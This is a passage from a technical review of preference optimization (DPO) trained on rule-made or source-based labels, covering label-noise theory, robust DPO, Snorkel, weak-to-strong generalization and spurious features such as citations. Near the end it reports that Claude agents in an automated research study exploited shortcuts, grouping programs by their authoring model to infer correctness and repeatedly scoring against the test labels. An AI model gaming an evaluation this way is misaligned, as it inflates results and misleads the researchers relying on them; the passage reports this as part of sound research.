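This is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, so $A/B$ rises with $G/N$. In the ideal case, DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of $A/B$ plus a constant, so it ranks answers in the same order as it would with perfect labels.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that ranking answers in the true order is enough for a reward's ideal policy to have a higher average quality than the reference model. Their proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability and that the answers aren't all equally good.

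Contamination also limits how large the reward can get. As $L$ goes from zero to infinity, $A/B$ goes only from $(1-a)/(1-b)$ to $a/b$. In the tool example, the range is 0.5 to 1.33, which gives the earlier scores of −0.69 for a wrong answer and 0.29 for a correct one. If the sources were pure, the gap between those two scores would be infinite.

Metodiev and colleagues tested the idea by training a small neural network on 150,000 simulated jets in two samples, one with 80% quark jets and one with 20%. The network distinguished quark jets from gluon jets about as well as a network trained on pure samples.

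### What the agreement rate shows

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, work out how contamination changes two common measures of a classifier. One is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random good example above a random bad one. The other is balanced error, the average of the error rates on good and on bad examples. Their result for AUC can be written as

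$$\text{AUC}_{\text{mixed}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is one minus balanced error, so it follows the same formula. Contamination therefore pulls every classifier's score towards one half by the same factor, without changing which classifier scores best.

In the tool example, $a-b$ is 0.2, so even a perfect judge of correctness would agree with the rule's labels only 60% of the time. A judge with a true AUC of 80% would agree 56% of the time. A developer should therefore expect low agreement with the labels from a model that has learned only correctness.

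These formulas are exact when the loss counts errors, and also for any symmetric loss, meaning one where $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant. DPO's logistic loss is not symmetric. Under contamination, it equals $(a-b)$ times the clean loss plus extra terms, which are smallest when all answers get the same score. By the proof above, a model that can represent $A/B$ exactly will still rank answers correctly, but the extra terms may change the ranking a more limited model learns.

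### The cost in data

Contamination shrinks the useful signal to a fraction $a-b$ of its original size but doesn't shrink the random variation between examples. The error of an average over $n$ examples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a developer needs 25 times as many examples to detect a signal one fifth as large with the same confidence.

Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, prove a version of this for classifiers. In their bound on the error, the sample size appears only in the product $n(a-b)^2$, so the data needed grows roughly as $1/(a-b)^2$. Two sources that are correct 80% and 20% of the time need about 3 times as much data as pure sources. Sources that are correct 80% and 60% of the time need 25 times as much, and at 80% and 70% they need 100 times as much. If Geng and colleagues' 271,000 pairs had come from sources that were correct 80% and 60% of the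 time, they would have been about as useful as 11,000 clean pairs.

Ties, the 56% of pairs whose answers are equally correct, account for more than half of the extra pairs needed. If a developer could find and remove them, the same rough calculation would give 11 original pairs for each clean one instead of 25. The rest of the extra pairs are needed because some labels mark the less correct answer as preferred.

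### Correcting for random flips

Even if flips leave the order intact, they weaken the preferences that DPO learns. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, derive a formula for this. Let $P$ be the true probability that one answer beats another, and let $\eta$ be the share of labels that random flips reverse. The ideal DPO model then learns the probability

$$P_\eta = P + (1-2P)\,\eta$$

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

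$$P_\eta - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When 27% of the labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% becomes 68%. Every preference moves towards 50%, but none crosses it if fewer than half the labels are wrong. The formula treats each pair separately. A real model must give each answer a single implicit reward, so it usually can't match the formula for all pairs at once.

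Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant. That is true of the strength of the preferences it learns, but a developer can partly make up for the loss by lowering $\beta$. When margins are small, flipping 27% of the labels has about the same effect on the final policy as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.22.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss directly. Write $m$ for the margin and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss the same pair would have with its labels swapped. If every label has a known chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, robust DPO uses

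$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why it works, take a pair whose margin would be $m$ with the correct label. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m)$$

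The two $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, leaving the loss on clean labels. The flip rate must be below one half. At one half, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information.

The guarantee covers models in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for the prompt. With $d$ features and $n$ pairs, the error in the weights is at most on the order of

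$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Robust DPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO on clean labels, which is about 5 times as many at a flip rate of 27% and 25 times as many at 40%.

To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, and conservative DPO, an earlier method that adds the $\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$ term instead of subtracting it, averaged 0.83.

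Robust DPO needs a value for $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually can't determine from the pairs. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, explain that the mixing proportions can't be determined from mixed data without a further restrictive assumption. Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. Under a source rule, a developer could instead estimate it by checking a few hundred pairs by hand.

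### Finding the wrong labels

A single flip rate can't show which labels are wrong, so many newer methods treat pairs individually. *PORT* (2026) sorts robust versions of DPO by whether they smooth the labels, filter out suspect pairs or reweight them.

ROPO combines reweighting with filtering. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts, including many mislabelled ones. ROPO reduces that weight and drops the pairs with the highest loss between rounds of training. With 40% of labels artificially flipped, its win rate fell by at most 4%. The ordinary DPO loss is unreliable for this kind of filtering. Liang and colleagues calculate that if 30% of labels are wrong and the true preference in two pairs is 60%, the model's probabilities must already be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the loss is sure to be higher on a mislabelled pair than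 on a clean one.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1 and estimates it along with the model. The reliability stays at 1 when the label matches the model's preference and can fall to 0 when the two strongly conflict, in which case training treats the label as reversed. The method's win rate didn't decline as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO on clean labels, possibly because the "clean" labels contained errors too.

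They also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose someone knows the true margin $d$ of a pair and has to guess from a single label whether that label was flipped, given a 50% chance of a flip. The best guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 12% for a margin of 2. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires margins on the order of $\log n$, or about 12.5 for 271,000 pairs.

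Other methods relax the assumption that flips are random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair, but Luo and colleagues point out that this works reliably only if the model of the flips is correct. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They remove the pairs whose flips could change training the most.

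Nishimori and colleagues replace DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one, which removes the extra terms and doesn't require knowing the flip rate. But a symmetric loss can't recover probabilities, so the ideal model learns which answer usually wins but not how often it wins.

### Where the cancellation fails

The proof used the same $G$ and $N$ for both sources, which assumes that good answers follow the same distribution whichever source wrote them, and that bad answers do too. Scott and Zhang state the same assumption, as do Charoenphakdee and colleagues. Metodiev and colleagues warn that it may fail in their application, because quark jets from different types of collision differ slightly. They avoided the problem in their experiment by shuffling jets from the same pure samples into both mixtures.

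A source marker violates this assumption. Let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the distributions of good answers from the two sources. If no text can be both good and bad, the ratio for a good answer becomes

$$\frac{A(y)}{B(y)} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{G_A(y)}{G_B(y)}$$

The factor $a/b$ reflects quality. The other factor reflects how typical the text is of one source's good answers compared with the other's, and the proof doesn't limit its size. Bad answers get a similar factor.

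Citations do this in the tool example. The label is still wrong in 27% of the pairs where correctness differs, but the errors are no longer spread evenly:

| Which answer has citations | Share of all pairs | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 26% | 0.5% |
| Both or neither | 8% | 27% |
| Only the wrong one | 10% | 97% |

The errors are concentrated in the pairs where only the wrong answer has citations. Menon and colleagues require a flip rate below one half for every example, and an average below one half doesn't ensure that.

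A much weaker marker would be enough to reverse the ranking. If citations appeared in 62% of tool-assisted answers and 38% of unaided ones, they would count for as much as correctness. With any larger difference, a wrong answer with citations would rank above a correct answer without them.

Correcting for random flips can make matters worse. Robust DPO pushes each pair in the same direction as ordinary DPO but adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to its weight, which is 0.6 at a flip rate of 27%. Without citations, the correction would be exactly right, because it would turn the observed 73% preference for correct answers into 100%. But when only one of the two answers has citations, the label favours it 98.8% of the time. No feature could match the labels that often if 27% of them were random errors, so the same correction gives an impossible preference of 157%. The corrected loss then has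 no minimum, because the model can keep lowering it by favouring citations more strongly.

The other methods don't fix the problem either. For a pair where only the wrong answer has citations, conservative DPO would reduce the learned preference for it from 97% to about 71%, so the model would still prefer the wrong answer. A symmetric loss follows the majority of labels, which also favour the wrong answer. Once a model has learned to prefer citations, the pairs with the highest loss are those where only the rejected answer has them. These pairs make up only 1% of the data, but they are the only evidence against preferring citations. ROPO's filter would tend to drop them, and the reliability method might reverse their labels.

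A violated assumption doesn't always spoil the result. In *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues, 2019), a program splits documents into two groups by their similarity to a list of keywords, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. The theory assumes that relevant documents look alike in both groups, but those in the first group are closer to the keywords because the program selected them that way. The classifiers still performed reasonably well, probably because the keywords are closely related to the topic. Citations in the tool example have no such connection to correctness within either source.

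A method that models content-dependent label flips could in principle describe these errors, but someone would have to specify that citations cause them, because this can't be inferred from the labels. If the developer had wanted citations, the same two sources and rule would have produced the same dataset.

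## What classifiers trained on rule-made labels have learned

In theory, random labelling errors cancel out over a large dataset, but errors that follow a visible feature, such as citations, do not. Researchers in text classification have trained models on rule-made labels for about a decade, and their experiments show how well this distinction holds in practice.

### Snorkel and the label model

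Experts can often write rough rules for a task much faster than they can label thousands of examples. To detect spam, for instance, a rule might mark any message that contains "free prize" as spam and give no label to other messages. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, presented a system that turns such rules, called labelling functions, into training data. The method is known as data programming:

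1. Experts write several labelling functions, each of which votes for a label or abstains.
2. A label model estimates how accurate each function is and combines the votes into a probability for each label.
3. A classifier, usually a neural network, trains on those probabilities.

The classifier takes the whole message as input, not only the phrases in the rules, so it may generalize beyond the rules. If messages with "free prize" also tend to contain strange links, it can learn to recognize spam by the links.

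The label model infers accuracy from agreement and needs no correct labels. Suppose that each function is equally accurate on both classes, and that the functions make their mistakes independently. Let $c_i$ be twice the accuracy of function $i$ minus one, so that a coin toss has $c = 0$ and a perfect function has $c = 1$. Two functions then agree more often than they disagree by exactly $c_i c_j$. With three functions, the three products determine each accuracy:

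$$c_1^2 = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3}$$

Suppose three functions are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and the first and second agree on 62% of examples, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. The formula recovers the three accuracies from these agreement rates.

In a user study, experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and their models performed 45.5% better on average than models based on seven hours of hand labels. It is less clear how much the label model contributes. The survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that whether it beats a simple majority vote depends on the number of labelling functions. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) note in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that most label models do not beat majority voting by much once the final classifier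 has been trained.

The independence assumption can make the accuracy estimates wrong when rules share a bias. In the tool example, suppose a developer adds two functions to the source rule. One prefers the answer with citations and the other is a perfect judge of correctness, and both choose at random when the answers are equal. The source rule agrees with the citation function on 90% of pairs and with the judge on 60%, and those two agree with each other on 58%. The formula then gives the source rule an accuracy of 100%, the citation function 90% and the perfect judge 60%. The label model finds whatever hidden variable explains the agreement, which here is the source of the answer.

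### Random errors and rule-made errors

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues compared how random and rule-made label errors affect BERT, a language model that was then a standard choice for classification, in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022). For random errors, they corrupted the labels of AG-News, a set of English news articles in four categories. For rule-made errors, they used news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá that had been labelled by rules based on word lists. One rule used the names of African countries and capitals to assign the topic "Africa".

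With 70% of the AG-News labels wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test articles dropped by only about 10%. In Hausa, where the rules mislabelled about half the examples, accuracy dropped by up to 35%. Four methods designed to handle label noise improved accuracy by less than 4% on random errors and less than 1.5% on rule-made ones.

The AG-News and Hausa results are hard to compare, because AG-News has 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set has 2,045. Random noise of 70% over four categories is also milder than it sounds, because the correct label is still the most common, at 30% against 23% for each wrong one. The training losses are better evidence. Under random noise, mislabelled examples had higher losses than the others, and a threshold on the loss separated them with an AUC above 90%. Under rule-made noise, the losses separated them much less well, because BERT learned the wrong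 labels about as quickly as the right ones.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, asked how much of the reported success of weak supervision depended on clean data. They tested five training methods on eight datasets. When they used correctly labelled validation examples to choose the settings and the stopping point, all five methods beat the weak labels. When the rules labelled the validation set too, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. This makes sense because a model that copies the rules' errors gets a perfect score on a validation set with the same errors.

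The clean examples were also more useful for training than for validation. With ten per class, a model trained only on them usually matched or beat the weak-supervision methods, although finding names in text took 50 to 400 clean sentences. With 50 per class, pretraining on weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Clean examples that contradicted the rules were the most useful, and performance fell when more than 70% of the clean examples agreed with the weak labels.

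In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) object that existing benchmarks often combine simple tasks with poorly written rules. They built a new benchmark with more classes, tasks that require expert knowledge, and more carefully written rules. Training on a handful of clean examples may be harder to beat on easy tasks than on these.

*Weaker Than You Think* also shows that pretraining affects which errors a model copies. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, that had been pretrained on 1 million, 10 million or 100 billion words. The versions with little pretraining fit the weak labels faster than the true ones. Early in training, the version with the most pretraining predicted the true labels better than the weak labels it was training on. With more training, its predictions moved towards the weak labels.

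### Strong students and weak teachers

A weaker model can also take the place of the rules. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They wanted to know whether the large model, the student, would outperform its teacher or merely imitate it. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

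$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the performance of the same strong model trained on correct labels. In an image-recognition test, for example, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets, with students from the GPT-4 family, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from near zero with the smallest teachers to above 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size. PGR was usually only about 0.1 on the task closest to preference optimization, which was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

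The students also copied some of their teachers' errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked and then declined within a single pass over the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the size gap was largest. The added term works mainly by reducing imitation of the teacher's errors.

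Burns and colleagues also held the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern, which is a much fairer comparison than AG-News against Hausa. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's features for science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors and hardly improved on it. When the same number of errors fell at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the teacher's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the teacher's own.

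They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated the teacher's label. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding the confidence term, which had given a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, raised the average to only 0.046.

So students tend to copy errors that they can predict from the input and correct the rest. A source marker resembles the added sentence because the student can use it to guess the label without judging the answer.

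### When a student can correct predictable errors

Whether a student copies its teacher's errors depends on how easily it learns them compared with the truth. Predictability alone doesn't explain which errors it copies, because a teacher's errors are always predictable in principle. As Lang and colleagues point out, a rule or a model without randomness gives the same input the same label every time. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

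Lang and colleagues explain this with neighbouring examples. Suppose a rule labels film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It mislabels a complaint about an "incredible" waste of time as positive, but correctly labels similar complaints that use "horrible". A student that treats similar reviews alike can't copy the error without also getting many of those neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on the two words.

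Their bound makes this precise. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label,

$$\text{err}_{\text{true}} \le \text{err}_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

- $\text{err}_{\text{true}}$ is the student's error rate on the true labels.
- $\text{err}_{\text{weak}}$ is how often the student disagrees with the rule.
- $\alpha$ is the rule's error rate, which must be below one half.
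- $c$, the expansion, measures how well connected the two groups of examples are. Any large enough share $s$ of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share $cs$ of the mislabelled ones.

If $c$ is above two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student must be closer to the truth than to the rule.

They tested the idea on film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours and a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model as the student. Among negative reviews that the rule covered, expansion was about 0.85, and the error rate fell from 11% for the rule to 4% for the student. Among positive reviews, expansion was about 0.50, and the error rate rose from 33% to 35%. The student's error rates are the worst of five runs. The expansion figures are estimates from a rough search, but the class with higher expansion was the one that improved.

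By the same reasoning, a student that scored an answer the same with and without its citations couldn't learn the citation errors. But ordinary training on rule-made pairs doesn't require the two scores to be equal.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a similar conclusion for linear students and squared error. They split a teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In general, neither the teachers' accuracy nor any amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell such settings apart, but a few correct labels can be enough.

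Other theories describe conditions on training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student has more capacity than its teacher, it has stronger or different regularization, or its training stops early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reviews a well-known bound, under which the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree, minus a residual. But the bound typically assumes that the student can represent the truth, and disagreement doesn't help if the student has abandoned correct labels.

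### Reward models trained on rules

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of labelling functions on preference pairs. Its functions compared two answers by length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, sentiment, how many numbers they contained, and whether they used certain words and phrases. Unlike source rules, these functions use the text, but only its surface features. Snorkel combined their votes into weak labels, and a reward model was trained on these plus a small set of original labels.

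On HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences, the combined rules matched the human choice only 53% of the time. Adding roughly 130,000 pairs labelled by these rules to 14,472 human-labelled pairs didn't help. This is unsurprising because, even if the rules' errors were random, those pairs would be worth fewer than 500 clean ones by the rough formula for the effect of label noise.

The rules worked better on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the answers. Adding the 1,890 most confident weak labels to 2,419 original labels raised the reward model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 61.3% to 63.4%. Adding 21,242 weak labels instead lowered it to 59.3%. The largest gain, from 71.2% to 78.2%, came from adding 16,522 newly generated pairs to MT-Bench, a small human-labelled set, although the test set had only 386 examples.

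These gains don't show that the reward models learned to judge quality. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured agreement with each dataset's own labels, and on MT-Bench those labels favored the longer answer in about 70% of the comparisons that the length rule decided. A reward model that had learned to prefer long answers would therefore also have scored well. The danger is that a longer answer can be worse. When a prompt asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the answer "What year?" to "1867".

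In more recent work, a language model writes the rules. For *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 52 judging programs, Snorkel combined their votes, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on the resulting labels. On the hard chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test for reward models, it scored 2.2 or 8.7 percentage points higher, depending on the training data, than the same model trained on a language model's judgments. It scored lower on ordinary chat and reasoning. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on program-made labels outperformed one trained on a proprietary model's preferences, at a fiftieth of the API cost. Rules can evidently compete with judges, but overall scores don't show which of the programs' errors the reward models copied.

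Weak-to-strong training on preference pairs has also improved. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach a 4-billion-parameter one to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, favours training examples whose weak labels match those of their neighbours, much as Lang and colleagues' theory would suggest.

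The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the correct labels as often as they liked, so the test set also served as clean validation data. The best method did transfer to mathematics and coding, but when Wen and colleagues tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

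The agents also found shortcuts. The coding task was to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Wen and colleagues had collected programs from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer, but the agents grouped the programs by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

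## Why a mark of the source can outweigh the intended property

A spurious feature predicts the labels but isn't part of what the developer wants the model to learn. Under a source rule, the spurious features are the source markers, such as the citations in the tool example. How much a model relies on a feature depends on how well it predicts the label and how easily the model can learn it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these predictivity and availability.

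A source marker can predict the label better than the intended property does and also be easier to recognize. In the tool example, citations predict the label better than correctness does, and a few characters are enough to identify them, while judging correctness may require working out the answer.

### How well a marker predicts the label

A guess based on a feature is right with probability one half plus half the gap between the feature's rates in the two sources, the formula that gave 90% for citations and 60% for correctness. To prove it, let $\Delta$ be 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 otherwise. The guess is right with probability 1, 0 or one half in these three cases, which equals $(1+\Delta)/2$. The average of $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rates, which gives the formula. Curci and colleagues assume in their proof that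 the two sources answer independently, but the formula doesn't need this, since the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages.

A larger dataset measures the two rates more precisely but doesn't shrink the gap between them.

An overall gap of zero doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the favoured source uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, the other source does the reverse, and half the prompts are of each kind. Headings then predict the label no better than chance over the whole dataset, but they predict it 80% of the time within each subject, and a model can easily tell mathematics from coding. Curci and colleagues prove that the formula holds within any such group of prompts, and point out that style markers often belong to one subject, like the box that many models draw around a final mathematical answer.

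Weak markers also become more predictive when combined. If ten unrelated habits each appear in 60% of one source's answers and 40% of the other's, each habit alone predicts the label only 60% of the time, the same as correctness in the tool example. Comparing how many of the habits each answer has predicts the label 81% of the time.

### DPO as logistic regression

The weight DPO gives a feature doesn't depend only on how well the feature predicts the label. Moya and colleagues work this out for log-linear policies, simplified models in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant that depends on the prompt.

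Let $\Delta$ now be a list of differences, one per feature, between the chosen and the rejected answer. Let $w$ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The constant for the prompt cancels, so the margin is $m = \beta\, w\cdot\Delta$ and the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, w\cdot\Delta)\big]$$

This is logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, applied to differences between answers. Its gradient is

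$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\big]$$

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta$. In the tool example, $\mu$ is 0.2 for correctness and 0.8 for citations, so the first update raises the weight on citations four times as much as the weight on correctness.

To find where training ends up, Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small and replace $\sigma(-m)$ with the straight line $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{m}{4}$. The gradient becomes

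$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\, w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of average products $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\Delta_j]$ for every two features $i$ and $j$. Training stops when the gradient is zero, which gives the linearized equilibrium:

$$\Sigma\, w^* = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The solution is unique if no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. The straight line differs from $\sigma(-m)$ by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. At larger margins the approximation soon fails, because the line keeps falling below zero while $\sigma(-m)$ levels off.

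### Two routes to a spurious weight

With one intended feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the equilibrium weight on the spurious feature is

$$w_s^* = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

The theorem of Moya and colleagues is that this weight is generally not zero if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ isn't zero.

If $\mu_s$ isn't zero, the spurious feature is more common on one side of the pairs. Moya and colleagues call this mean bias, and it gives citations their weight in the tool example.

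If $\Sigma_{sc}$ isn't zero, differences in the spurious feature are correlated with differences in the intended one. Moya and colleagues call the result correlation leakage, and it can happen even when the spurious feature is equally common on both sides. Suppose half of each source's answers are long. In the favoured source, 90% of long answers and 70% of short ones are correct, compared with 70% and 50% in the other source. Length alone can't predict the label, but its equilibrium weight is about −0.10, against 0.48 for correctness, both multiplied by $2/\beta$. The weight is negative because long answers are more often correct in both sources, so a correct short answer is slightly stronger evidence of the better source than a correct long one.

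The two terms in the numerator can also cancel in a natural case, although Moya and colleagues treat such cancellation as a coincidence that almost never occurs. Suppose 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers have headings, whichever source wrote them. Headings are then more common among the chosen answers, but their weight is exactly zero because correctness already accounts for the difference. Wrong labels cancel out under this same assumption. The assumption protects a model only if it can recognize correctness, since otherwise it will use the headings instead.

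A similar exception applies to careful annotators. If their choices follow Bradley–Terry with a score that depends only on the intended features, and the model has access to those features, ordinary logistic regression recovers the annotators' weights, which are zero for all other features. So the theorem is a more serious concern for source rules than for labels from careful annotators.

### Citations against correctness

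For the tool example, the equilibrium equations are

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.44 & 0.16\\ 0.16 & 0.82\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}w_c\\ w_s\end{bmatrix} = \frac{2}{\beta}\begin{bmatrix}0.2\\ 0.8\end{bmatrix}$$

Here 0.44 is the share of pairs that differ in correctness, and 0.82 is the share that differ in citations. Leaving out the factor $2/\beta$, the solution gives correctness a weight of 0.107 and citations a weight of 0.955, about nine times as much. Without citations, the weight on correctness would be 0.2/0.44, or 0.455, about four times as much as it is with them.

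The exact optimum is less extreme. Multiplying each weight by $\beta$ gives its contribution to the margin, in nats:

| | Correctness, without citations in the data | Correctness, with citations in the data | Citations | Citations relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized equilibrium | 0.91 | 0.21 | 1.91 | 8.9 times |
| Exact optimum | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.39 | 4.5 times |

At the exact optimum, correctness keeps its full weight. The difference comes from how each version of the loss treats a margin that is already large. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

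$$\log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8} = \frac{(m-2)^2}{8} + \text{constant}$$

The linearized version of the loss is lowest when every pair has a margin of 2, and it rises when the margin is larger. Citations alone provide a margin of 1.91 in the 81% of pairs where only the chosen answer has them, which leaves very little for correctness to add. The true loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. It also depends heavily on the 18% of pairs in which both answers have citations or neither does, where only correctness distinguishes the two answers.

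The margin of 1.91 is too large for the small-margin assumption, so the nine-to-one ratio isn't a realistic forecast for this example. Moya and colleagues propose a correction for larger margins, which matched their simulations better, but it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the ratio would stay at nine to one.

### How a marker slows the learning of the property

Pairs with large margins have little influence on training, whichever feature made the margin large, so a model that has learned citations learns less about anything else from most pairs. This effect is real, but the linearized equilibrium exaggerates it.

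In the tool example, suppose the weight on citations has reached its final value while the weight on correctness is still zero. The gradient on the correctness weight is then 22% as large as it was at the start, and about four fifths of it comes from the 18% of pairs whose answers match in citations. If plain gradient descent learns both features together from zero, the correctness weight reaches half its final value in more than twice as many steps as it would without the citation feature. The weight on citations stays between four and five times the weight on correctness throughout training.

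*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class. But a network trained on this data won't confidently classify an example that has only the rarer feature, because learning the common feature has already reduced the gradient from the examples that have both.

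Starvation is worst when the marker separates the data completely. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with a small network that classifies points in a plane. When no straight line separates the two classes, the network learns to use both coordinates. If the points shift slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is enough to separate the classes, the network learns to use only that coordinate. In the tool example, if citations separated the two sources completely, no pairs would match in citations, and the push towards correctness would fade towards zero as the margins grew.

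The calculation so far assumes that the model's internal signals for correctness and citations are equally strong. If the correctness signal is weaker, the gap in learning speed is much larger. With plain gradient descent, a weaker signal reduces both the gradient on its weight and the effect of that weight on the margin, so learning speed depends on the square of the signal's strength. A signal one third as strong takes about nine times as many steps to learn. A short training run could therefore end when the model has learned to favor citations but has barely begun to favor correctness, even though the exact optimum gives correctness its full weight.

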